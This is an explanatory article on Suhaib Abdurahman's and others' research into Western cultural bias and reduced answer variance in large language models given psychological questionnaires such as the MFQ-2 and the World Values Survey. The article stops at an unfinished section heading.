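# Suhaib Abdurahman on Western bias and lost moral diversity in large language models

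## What Abdurahman argues, and the ideas it rests on

Suhaib Abdurahman is a social psychologist who gives psychological tests to large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He and his colleagues argue that the models' answers resemble those of a narrow, mostly Western group of people and vary far less than people's answers do. For these and other reasons, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* that psychologists should not use models in place of human participants, a substitution some researchers had begun to discuss seriously.

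Abdurahman trained as a process engineer at the Technical University of Berlin, added a psychology degree at the Free University of Berlin, and did his doctoral work at the University of Southern California (USC) with Morteza Dehghani, a professor of psychology and computer science. On his website's *About Me* page, he writes that he now works as a researcher and applied scientist between social psychology and machine learning. His recent work is more about building systems than criticizing them. During an internship at Amazon, he led the work for *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for AI agents to rate one another's warmth and competence and use the ratings to coordinate.

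### WEIRD people

The "Western" part of the argument comes from a complaint that psychologists had already made about their own field. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) coined the acronym WEIRD for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic societies. They cited a count of participants in the leading journals of six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. About 68 percent came from the United States and 96 percent from Western industrialized countries, which held about 12 percent of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

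Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative studies of visual illusions, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and several other subjects. Results differed substantially between populations, and WEIRD people were frequent outliers. Psychologists who used narrow samples therefore could not assume that people everywhere would respond alike, or that their participants were typical. The three psychologists expected humans to have many psychological similarities, but argued that researchers could not tell which findings were universal and which were local with the participants they had.

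Societies are WEIRD to different degrees, so the two-way division the acronym suggests is too crude. Researchers have since built scales that measure each society's cultural distance from a reference point such as the United States. When Abdurahman and his colleagues call a model's answers WEIRD, it is useful to read this as meaning that the answers lie close to one end of a gradient.

### Moral foundations theory and the MFQ-2

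Much of the evidence about models concerns morality, and most of Abdurahman's part of it uses moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory holds that moral judgment rests on several distinct concerns, which people in every society can feel but which cultures build on differently. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first two protect individuals, and the rest hold groups together. American liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on the other three, so a set of scores partly indicates whose morality it resembles.

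The scales in the first questionnaire built on the theory were often unreliable outside the West, and a comparison of 27 societies found that people used the items too differently for their scores to be compared. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, therefore wrote a new one, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2). They began with 116 candidate statements and ended with 36. They tried successive versions on people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then ran the main study with 3,902 people from 19 populations.

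They also split fairness in two. Someone can want pay to follow effort and still want a more equal society, so a low score on one kind of fairness does not imply a high score on the other. The MFQ-2 accordingly has six scales:

- Care: avoiding emotional and physical damage to others.
- Equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes.
- Proportionality: reward in line with merit or contribution.
- Loyalty: cooperating with one's own group and competing with outsiders.
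- Authority: deference to legitimate authorities and defense of tradition.
- Purity: avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

Each scale has six statements. One of the purity statements compares the human body to a temple with something sacred inside it. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings.

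The temple item has no correct answer. A devout respondent may give it a 5 and a secular one a 1, and a psychologist wants both answers because the disagreement is part of what the questionnaire measures. Psychologists also look at how the scales correlate, such as whether people who score high on loyalty tend to score high on authority. They call this pattern of relationships a nomological network. Atari and colleagues found that the network differs between populations, with different foundations at its center.

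### Two places where a skew can enter

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. According to Abdurahman and colleagues, that text is mainly in English and mainly written by WEIRD people, so the model learns their habits of thought most thoroughly. In post-training, developers tune the model to behave as an assistant, often by having people judge its answers and adjusting it toward the ones they prefer. The choice of judges and the rules the company gives them can introduce a second skew. As a possible example, Abdurahman and colleagues tentatively link ChatGPT's strong emphasis on care to OpenAI's efforts to avoid a model that endorses harm.

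To correct the skew, developers need to know whether it comes from the text, which they would have to change, or from the tuning, which would require different judges or different instructions. Outsiders usually cannot tell which is responsible in a commercial model, because companies seldom publish their data or post-training methods. Researchers can learn more from openly available models by comparing versions from before and after the tuning, as Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which Abdurahman co-authored.

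### Four questions under one heading

Talk of "Western bias" in models tends to run together four questions that call for different evidence.

Researchers can measure a model's default answers by giving it a questionnaire without saying whose views to represent, then comparing its average with those of human groups. They have to measure how much its answers vary separately, because a model could match a population's average exactly and still leave out everyone who disagrees with that average. If a user asks how people in Egypt or Japan would respond, a model may predict their answers quite well even though its default answers look American, much as an anthropologist can describe beliefs she does not hold. None of these results would establish how a model affects the people who use it, including whether their writing or values drift toward its answers, because that requires studying the people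 themselves.

Abdurahman has measured language models' default answers and how much their answers vary. On whether models can predict a group's views, he and his co-authors mostly reviewed other people's work in 2024. They noted that telling ChatGPT to answer like a Democrat moves its answers to opinion polls in the expected direction, but that such instructions do not close the gap between the model and the group. Some studies found that the model gave simple stereotypes instead of the group's actual views. Abdurahman and his co-authors offered no data on whether users' values change.

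### The case against replacing participants

*PNAS Nexus*, a general science journal, published the 2024 paper in July. The argument is not Abdurahman's alone, since the paper has nine authors and he and Mohammad Atari, the lead author of the MFQ-2 work, contributed equally.

Abdurahman and colleagues begin with the early days of brain scanning, when some psychologists applied the method so carelessly that they produced nonsensical results. A group of skeptics demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon and finding apparently significant brain activity. Abdurahman and colleagues feared that psychologists would repeat the mistake with language models, and gave the practice a mocking name, GPTology. They define it as the "hurried and unjustified application" of models either as replacements for human participants or as an off-the-shelf method for analyzing any psychological text.

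Abdurahman and colleagues' case against replacing human participants with models was a response to the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues. In 2023, Dillion's group had found that GPT-3.5's moral judgments correlated substantially with people's and had asked whether models could take participants' place. The group had acknowledged limits, including trouble representing different populations. Abdurahman and colleagues objected more strongly and gave four reasons against replacement.

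Abdurahman and his coauthors first cite diversity as a reason not to replace human participants with language models. Psychology badly needs participants from outside the WEIRD world, and the match between model and human answers weakens as the human sample becomes less WEIRD. Psychologists coined the acronym to discourage one another from relying on convenient samples. Abdurahman's team says that replacing those samples with an even more convenient source that has the same slant would be a step backward.

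They add that models show too little variance, giving nearly the same reply every time even to questions on which people reasonably differ. They call this a "correct answer" bias. Their third reason is that GPT's moral scores do not relate to one another as human scores do, so the model fails to reproduce the expected nomological network. Their last reason is that researchers may come to rely on models, overestimate their own understanding, and neglect other methods.

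These reasons are not equally well supported. Data support the objections about diversity and variance. The network objection looks weaker, because the human benchmark pooled people from 19 populations, and Atari's earlier work had shown that the network varies between populations. The model's pattern could differ from the pooled pattern and still resemble that of some human group. The paper gives an argument about reliance on models but no measurements.

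Better models would also affect these problems differently. The authors expected models to improve and allowed that newer ones might overcome the problems with diversity and variation they had found, mostly in GPT-3.5. But improvement would not obviously reduce over-reliance, because a simulator that passed every test would tempt more researchers to stop recruiting people.

### Text analysis and reproducibility

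Much of the paper is about the other half of GPTology, using ChatGPT to label text. Abdurahman and colleagues had ChatGPT label the moral content of 2,983 social media posts and compared its labels with those of human raters. They scored it using F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both missed labels and false alarms. With instructions alone, ChatGPT scored 0.22. A simple word-counting method scored 0.27, and BERT, a much smaller and older language model that the team had trained on similar posts, scored 0.48. After the team trained ChatGPT on the same posts as BERT, it scored 0.53, the highest of the four. The result is a reason to train a model for the task before using it, but hardly a reason to avoid models altogether.

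Finally, they complain that results from commercial models are hard to reproduce. Companies update the models and, when the paper was written, withdrew old versions within three months to a year. Small changes in wording also affect the results more than they should. When the team changed the order in which its instructions defined the moral foundations, ChatGPT became 56 percent less likely to find care in a post and 164 percent more likely to find purity. The authors favor openly available models, which other researchers can keep and rerun, though they warn that openness does not make a model's workings understandable.

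Abdurahman and colleagues still say that studying how models respond to psychological tests is worthwhile and should supplement research on humans. They can also imagine using models as research assistants, or as simulators where studies with people are impractical, provided researchers check the output against real human behavior.

### What the warning covers

The phrase "countering homogenization" in the 2024 abstract concerns psychological science and is not a prediction about culture. It has two parts that are easy to confuse.

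One is that the evidence narrows. If synthetic participants replace real ones, a discipline that already studies a small part of humanity will study an even smaller one, and its findings will generalize even less well. The other is that scientists work in fewer ways. Here Abdurahman and his coauthors draw on the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett, who describe "scientific monocultures" in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). In a monoculture, some methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the alternatives. AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do, which makes it harder for a field to notice this happening. Science then becomes less innovative and more prone to error.

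Either could happen without the other. A laboratory might convincingly simulate participants from fifty countries and still belong to a monoculture if every other laboratory asked the same model the same kinds of questions. The broader worry, that everyday chatbot use could make people's values more alike, comes largely from Abdurahman's colleagues.

### The 2025 Primer

Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues (2025) followed this work with *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research*, a practical guide and checklist for researchers who use models to code text or simulate human responses, and for reviewers of their papers. They advise researchers to share their prompts, code and settings and to record the exact version of the model, because performance can change between versions. In one case they cite, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell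 from 84 to 51 percent within three months. They also advise researchers to compare the model's output with human data, ideally on a sample chosen in advance, and not to treat a thousand runs of one model as a thousand independent people.

The tone is milder than in 2024. The Primer allows that models might complement or even replace participants in experiments if the researchers running the simulation can show that it works, ideally by repeating part of the study with human participants. It calls models' ability to mirror human behavior an open empirical question and expects that experiments on people will often remain the better choice.

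## Whose values the models' answers resemble

Abdurahman and his coauthors wrote in 2024 that models match people less well outside the WEIRD world. For this they relied on *Which Humans?* (2023), a preprint by Atari, Xue and colleagues that Abdurahman had not worked on. *Which Humans?* treated OpenAI's GPT as one more country in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's views on subjects such as religion, family, politics and trust. Three people worked on both papers, so the later one is not independent support for the earlier one.

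### GPT as a country

The human data in this comparison are unusually good. The survey covers 94,278 people in 65 nations, with a representative sample of adults in each. They answered between mid-2017 and early 2022, mostly in face-to-face interviews. Atari and colleagues asked GPT the same questions, collected 1,000 answers to each, and had 262 variables left after cleaning the data. They call the model only "GPT", so the result applies to an unspecified version that was available in 2023.

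Across all the variables, GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. GPT's answers still weren't typical of Americans, though. When the team reduced the data to fewer underlying dimensions, GPT was an outlier on two of the first four.

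The preprint's best-known figure is a correlation of -.70 between a nation's cultural distance from the United States and how well GPT's answers tracked that nation's own. The team scored each nation by correlating GPT's answers with the nation's average answers across all the variables. Cultural distance was available for 49 of the nations. The scores fell as distance grew, and -.70 expresses how consistently they fell, not how often GPT agreed with Americans.

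The similarity scores also rose with a country's human development index (.85), income per person (.85) and rate of internet use (.69). These checks strengthen the finding because they do not use the United States as a reference point. They also make it harder to tell which trait GPT's answers reflect, because the countries that are rich, have high internet use and are culturally Western are largely the same ones. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) tried to separate the parts of the acronym, using five models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the most WEIRD, particularly on the Western and Democratic parts, and the openly available multilingual model BLOOM was the least. The countries that the models resembled did not clearly differ in wealth from the others, which is hard to reconcile with the .85 for income in *Which Humans?*.

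Atari and colleagues also tested GPT's thinking style. They gave it 20 sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. WEIRD people more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. Among 31 human populations, GPT's choices came closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

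They also asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete a sentence beginning "I am". Like WEIRD people, GPT listed mostly personal attributes, with fewer of the family and social roles that people elsewhere tend to mention. Since the question was about the average person, this result shows how GPT describes people in general, not how it answers by default.

As of August 2026, the senior author, Joseph Henrich, still listed *Which Humans?* on his website as a preprint. Atari told a journalist that his team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish. MacAndrew (2026) reported in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* that the results were largely unchanged. The article names no models and gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about current systems. If the Spanish result holds, the language of the question cannot fully explain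 the results. Atari points to the training data and the human feedback used in post-training, but *Which Humans?* tested neither.

### Leanings within a society

A model whose answers look Western might still answer much more like some Westerners than others. In 2024, Abdurahman and colleagues looked for such differences in two ways.

One analysis used social media posts that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had labeled for moral content. The human annotators of the same posts had also filled in questionnaires about themselves, so Abdurahman and colleagues could test which annotators ChatGPT tended to agree with. The odds of agreement were 142 percent higher for more individualistic annotators and 30 percent lower for more collectivist ones. Conservatism made little difference, lowering the odds by 4 percent. The odds were also higher for annotators who were agreeable (by 156 percent) or open-minded (by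 1,244 percent).

Some of the other figures are much larger. The odds that ChatGPT agreed with an annotator rose by 31,159 percent with the annotator's endorsement of care and by 21,215 percent with endorsement of proportionality. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so they can grow almost without limit while the chance stays below 100 percent. If ChatGPT agreed with an annotator half the time, raising the odds by 142 percent would bring agreement to about 71 percent, which is a believable difference. Raising them by 31,159 percent would bring it to 99.7 percent, which is hard to believe of a model that did so badly on the task overall.

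Figures like that usually come from extrapolating a statistical model beyond its data. If the number describes a full-point difference on a five-point scale, and nearly all the annotators scored within a point of one another on care, then it describes a difference that rarely occurs among them. The estimates also become unstable when a few people supply many of the labels, or when annotators' scores on different foundations are correlated. The direction of the care result may well be right, since ChatGPT also overemphasized care when it answered the MFQ-2, but the figure is not a reliable measure of the effect's size.

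The paper's statements about equality also contradict each other. It first reports that ChatGPT agreed less with annotators who valued equality, with odds 97 percent lower. A few sentences later, it describes agreement with "proportionality and equality endorsing annotators" and calls this consistent with earlier findings that ChatGPT leans toward the libertarian left. The equality result is best left out of any argument until someone rechecks the data.

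Even the reliable figures measure only agreement about which values a post appeals to, not whether people share those values. Two people can agree that a post appeals to loyalty even if only one of them cares about loyalty.

In the other, more direct comparison, Abdurahman and colleagues gave ChatGPT a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, roughly a preference for obedience, convention and harshness toward rule-breakers, and compared its answers with those of 1,020 people. ChatGPT scored between a third and a half of a standard deviation lower than men, White participants and people aged 18 to 24, but about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than participants who called themselves liberal.

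Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found a similar lean in 21 later models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kirgis used 116 short descriptions of bad behavior, each written to violate one moral foundation or only a social convention. Examples include a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam and an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company has done. The models rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample from a study published in 2015.

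The models ranked the acts roughly as Americans had. On average, though, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty. Within almost every company's range, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to that average than recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

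This makes "WEIRD" seem too broad a label. The people in Kirgis's comparison were all Americans, and the newer models were moving away from the American average, toward the pattern that moral foundations researchers associate with American liberals. A model's values can therefore be close to those of the United States in a comparison of countries and still represent the American public poorly. Kirgis could not establish the cause, but he suggests that companies may be training models for honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty in the test's scenarios.

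### Predicting a country's values

A model can wrongly predict what Nigerians value, whatever its own default answers are. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, is the largest test of such predictions. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. Abdurahman is not an author.

The team had MFQ-2 answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. They asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each country would answer the same questions (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). They asked each question ten times, which produced 103,680 estimates. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

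The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in the West, and they underestimated equality and purity almost everywhere, particularly in less Western countries. Across all six foundations combined, their estimates were furthest from the survey results in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

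Zewail and colleagues tested whether the use of English explained the pattern. They translated the survey into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, gave it to another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of people outside the West. They found the same pattern using a different theory, which divides morality into seven forms of cooperation, and a dataset covering 63 countries and 29 languages.

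The main weakness is the human sample. The team collected it online, and people who fill in online questionnaires in Morocco or Nigeria may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbors. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but that does not correct for these differences. If the online respondents were more Westernized than their compatriots, however, a better sample could show a larger gap between the models' answers and those of people in these countries.

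The word "stereotyping" in the title may be too strong for these errors. A stereotype usually exaggerates how much groups differ, and these errors could come from understating the differences. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portraits of different countries were nearly alike, close to the middle on almost every dimension and far from the survey values. A model that guessed about the same score for every country would guess too high where people give low ratings and too low where they give high ones. If Westerners give lower ratings overall, such guessing alone would produce much of the pattern that Zewail and colleagues found. A habit in some countries of rating most statements highly, whatever their content, would also produce much of it. The estimates would still be wrong and a bad substitute for a survey, but the errors would reflect too little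 knowledge of how countries differ more than prejudice against any group.

Models do represent some of the similarities between cultures. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how far apart 43 countries are in the internal workings of several models and compared those distances with distances in the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from .28 to .54, depending on the model and the part of it examined. Geographic distance alone gave a correlation of .25. Countries that were closer in the survey were also closer in the models, even among pairs that were equally far apart on the map. A model can therefore represent roughly which cultures are alike and still incorrectly predict what people in any one of them would answer.

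When a question names no country, models seem to default to European values. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the answers models gave as a "typical person" fell in the Catholic European zone of a well-known map of world values, though most people live outside that region.

### Contrary results and the wording of the test

Not every study finds a liberal lean. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert and colleagues (2024) gave the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire to various models and compared the scores with those of politically moderate Americans. The models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than the moderates did, a pattern usually associated with conservatives and close to the opposite of what Kirgis found. The two studies used different models and different tests, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

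Abdurahman's own data suggest that a small change to a test can easily alter its result. Reordering the definitions, with the same model and posts, made ChatGPT find less care and more purity in social media posts. It also made ChatGPT less likely to find equality (-62 percent) and loyalty (-33 percent), and more likely to find authority (+71 percent). Apart from loyalty, the labels moved from the foundations that liberals stress toward the ones that conservatives stress. A researcher who happened to begin with the other order could have reached a different conclusion about ChatGPT's moral outlook.

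Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this problem on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an answer's full text instead of its number. Neither change affects a question's meaning, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries.

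They also reexamined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The model showed a ranking when it had to favor one country's people or the other's, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that every time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling two choices from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings from such tasks do not hold.

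This problem probably does less damage to *Which Humans?* than to studies with a handful of questions. Random effects of wording would tend to weaken the relationship between GPT's answers and cultural distance, yet the correlation was strong, at -.70 across 49 nations. A consistent quirk in how GPT answers is more worrying. If GPT favored moderate options, for instance, its answers would move closer to those of any country whose people also favor them, for reasons unrelated to values. Repeating the survey with the options reversed would do much to settle this. Khan and colleagues want researchers to commit to their methods in advance and then try to overturn their own results, but they do not call such surveys worthless.

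The objection applies more strongly to small differences and to single foundations. For example, the 4 percent gap for conservative annotators is far smaller than the effect of reordering a few definitions.

### Moral profiles of newer models

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (April 2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. On the older moral foundations questionnaire, the models generally showed the familiar ordering, scoring higher on fairness and avoiding harm than on purity, authority and loyalty. Each model's scores were fairly stable when the team repeated the test.

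The scores were less stable across languages. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on purity, loyalty and authority than they did in English, and lower on fairness. This doesn't fit well with the unchanged Spanish results that Atari described, though Spanish may be too close to English culturally to reveal much. In a second round of testing that June, the moral questionnaire was also the most sensitive of the seven to reworded instructions. In about a quarter of cases, the models gave no usable answer to the loyalty items even after five attempts, so the loyalty scores describe only the remaining answers.

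Shao and colleagues compared the models with people on personality but not on morality, so the ordering is weak evidence of whose values the answers resemble. The 1,282 Norwegians in Andersen and Dichas (2026), *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, produced the same ordering, scoring care and fairness about five to seven points above the other three foundations on a scale from 6 to 36. Andersen and Dichas also gave the questionnaire to six openly available models.

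The researchers first checked whether the models were actually answering the questions. The questionnaire includes two control items with an obvious answer, and only three of the six models passed as reliably as people do. The others gave flat or middling answers that looked almost human on average but did not depend on the item's content. One of the three that passed, Qwen3-8B, failed when the researchers reversed the scale, which suggests that it was responding to the position of the numbers. Matching a human population's average is therefore not enough to show a resemblance, and studies without such a check may have treated answers that did not depend on the questions as evidence of values.

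The two models that passed both ways had different profiles. Google's Gemma 4 scored about six points above Norwegians on both care and fairness and close to them on loyalty, authority and purity, so it looked like an exaggerated version of a Western liberal profile. Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, exceeded Norwegians by less on care and fairness, but it scored 26.7 on purity, well above their 20.0. The usual account of Western bias would not predict that difference.

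## How little the answers vary, and what the models represent inside

Most of these comparisons concern average answers. To learn how much a model's answers vary, Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the MFQ-2 questionnaire 1,000 times and compared its scores with those of the 3,902 people in the main MFQ-2 study. They chose the MFQ-2 partly because it came out in 2023, probably too late for its exact statements to appear in GPT-3.5's training text. A model that had seen them might repeat memorized answers.

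GPT-3.5's scores varied far less than people's on all six foundations. Their variance was 43 to 121 times smaller, depending on the foundation, even though the team had used the settings that make the model's output most variable. Variance averages squared distances, so the gap is smaller, though still very large, on the questionnaire's own scale, where the standard deviation of human scores was about 7 to 11 times that of GPT-3.5's.

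The team then tried six other questionnaires on personality, authoritarianism, the desire for definite answers, the enjoyment of thinking, and two aspects of thinking style, with human samples of 315 to 3,924 people. ChatGPT's answers generally varied less than people's on these as well. A much smaller, openly available model based on Meta's LLaMA responded similarly, which suggests that the problem was not limited to OpenAI's models.

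### Correct-answer bias

A member of the same team had already run into this problem by accident. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with about 1,000 runs of GPT-3.5 in place of the participants. They took the studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had repeated well-known experiments on people. They could not carry out their planned analysis for six of the 14 studies because almost every run gave the same answer to a central question. They called this the "correct answer" effect and set the threshold at 99 percent of runs.

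One question asked whether it is permissible to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five people. GPT-3.5 answered no in all 1,030 runs, while 17 percent of the people in Many Labs 2 answered yes. Another question offered a choice between $50 and a kiss from a favorite movie star. People split almost evenly, but GPT-3.5 chose the kiss in every run.

Such uniformity need not reflect a stable view. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its politics, it answered "strongly conservative" in 99.6 percent of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it answered "strongly liberal" in 99.3 percent. Both times the model picked the last option on the list. Six of the nine uniform answers they retested this way held up, including the one about the trolley. They could not tell whether the uniformity came from the training text, post-training, or some filter that OpenAI applied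 to the model's inputs or outputs.

Low variance also distorts the results of simulated experiments. Psychologists often measure an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so a small standard deviation makes the effect look large. People tend to judge an expensive scarf a more generous gift than a cheap coat. The size of this effect was 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. A psychologist who relied on the simulation to plan a study would recruit far too few people.

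### Where a model's variation comes from

A language model gives every possible next word a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is the temperature. As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring word approaches 1. Raising T makes the probabilities more even, until all words are almost equally likely. Park and colleagues used T = 1, at which the model samples words using its original probabilities.

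An invented example shows how a gap as large as the published one can arise. Suppose a model rating one MFQ-2 statement gives the answers "5", "4" and "3" scores of 6, 2 and 1, and the other answers have negligible probability. At T = 1, it answers 5 about 97.6 percent of the time, and its answers have a variance of about 0.043. If all six items for a foundation behave like this one and the model answers them independently, the variance of their average falls to about 0.007 because chance deviations partly cancel.

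Suppose that people's answers to each item have a variance of 1 and that any two items correlate at 0.5. The variance of a person's average is then (1 + 5 × 0.5) / 6, or about 0.58, which is some 81 times the model's, compared with 23 times on single items. The gap grows because someone who gives one purity statement a high rating tends to give the others high ratings too, so averaging removes less of the variation in people's answers than in the model's.

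The size of the gap therefore depends partly on procedure. The main text of the 2024 paper does not specify whether GPT-3.5 received the 36 statements one at a time or all together. In a single session, earlier answers can influence later ones, so less of the variation would cancel out. Park and colleagues observed this influence in runs where the model had labeled itself liberal. Its later moral answers were somewhat closer to those of human liberals than in runs where it had labeled itself conservative, although both sets of answers were closer to those of human conservatives.

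Raising the temperature would not solve the problem. At T = 2, the variance of the single item in the example rises from 0.043 to about 0.32, and a high enough setting could bring the model's total variance up to the human level, but the extra 3s and 4s would be noise. If the model answers items independently, a run that gives one purity statement a 3 is no more likely than any other run to rate the next one low, whereas a secular person who gave the first a 3 would probably rate the next one low too.

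Abdurahman and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection to the experiment. Running the same prompt 1,000 times is like asking one participant the same question 1,000 times, and the spread of the answers mainly reflects the model's confidence. The figures of 43 to 121 therefore compare the variation in one respondent's answers with the differences among thousands of people. Anyone who filled in the MFQ-2 repeatedly would probably look unusually consistent too. The experiment is good evidence against treating repeated runs as a sample of people, as researchers had been doing, but much weaker evidence that a model cannot produce a range of views when asked for them.

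### Asking one model to play many people

The obvious remedy is silicon sampling, in which a researcher writes 1,000 prompts that each describe a different person, or persona, instead of sending one prompt 1,000 times. The total variance is then the average variance within each persona's answers plus the variance between the personas' averages. When a single prompt is repeated, the second part is necessarily zero.

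In 2023, the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues used demographic descriptions to have GPT-3 simulate different groups, and proposed the method as an indirect way to collect data about people. Danica Dillion's group cited such work when it suggested that models could simulate a diverse set of participants. The idea is reasonable because models learn from text by many kinds of people, so a description of a person might bring out the opinions that usually go with it.

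Personas can change a model's moral answers. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised the models' average scores on authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most of the foundations. The researchers picked these three because their effects were large, so they are not typical. But when Park and colleagues repeated the trolley question with random combinations of traits, such as a Black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree, all 982 answers were still that pushing the man was impermissible.

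The variation that personas add may misrepresent the groups they stand for. Angelina Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this kind of misrepresentation results from how models are trained. Online text often doesn't distinguish what members of a group say about themselves from what outsiders say about them, so a persona may reproduce the outsiders' stereotype. Training also favors the most likely response, which reduces the disagreement a model shows within a group. If both arguments are right, silicon samples could exaggerate differences between groups and understate differences within them. These errors could offset each other, leaving a total variance similar to that of human answers.

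Models reproduce average answers more easily than variation. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared GPT-4's synthetic participants with people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. The average answers were reasonably close in all three countries, though across the full set of questions the match tended to be weaker in the two Gulf states. The synthetic participants were also more progressive and more financially literate than real ones. Surprisingly, given the usual account of Western bias, this skew was smaller in the Gulf states than in the United States.

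In the Primer, Abdurahman and colleagues advise researchers who cannot check a simulation against people to show that the model has the abilities the task requires, or to use established theory to constrain its answers. They also advise researchers to justify their choice of personas, since someone who tries enough persona descriptions may eventually get the result they want.

The Primer warns against treating a model's repeated answers as independent. Going from 10 runs to 1,000 makes the estimate of the model's average answer about ten times more precise, but it adds no information about people. A standard statistical test treats the runs as separate participants, so it can give a near-certain result that reflects a quirk of one model. Abdurahman and colleagues recommend hierarchical models, statistical methods that account for answers coming from the same source.

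### Response diversity in newer models

Models newer than GPT-3.5 also give answers that vary little, at least on some tasks. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a survey about buying products under different promotions. The models captured what a typical shopper does in each situation but missed most of the differences between shoppers. Several models predicted well which combinations of brand and promotion people would prefer, with correlations above .85. On whether people would buy at all, most models either gave answers with no variance or got the pattern across conditions backward. On how much people would buy, no model matched the human distribution as well as a simple baseline that ignored the promotions.

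Models' written answers can also be more alike than people's. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked people and models how drone operators should handle their data. The typical model answer raised four themes and the typical human answer only one, yet the model answers were more similar in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347. Part of that gap may come from length, because long answers that each list several common concerns will overlap. Some human priorities also appeared less often in the model answers. About 30 percent of people wanted their data deleted, compared with 11 percent of the model answers.

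Not every test finds too little variation. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reviews earlier work in which 43 models answered questions from the American Community Survey, a US government survey. The models' answers had higher entropy than people's, meaning they were spread more evenly over the options. The order of the options also biased the answers. An even spread, like a high temperature, is therefore poor evidence of diverse opinion, since a model that chose at random would have the highest entropy.

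Other results are more encouraging. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites evidence that training a model further on survey data brings its distribution of answers closer to those of human groups, and a study in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. Missing variance may do little harm when a researcher only wants to know which of two messages will persuade more people on average, but it matters much more to someone studying disagreement or minority views.

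### Correlations among moral values

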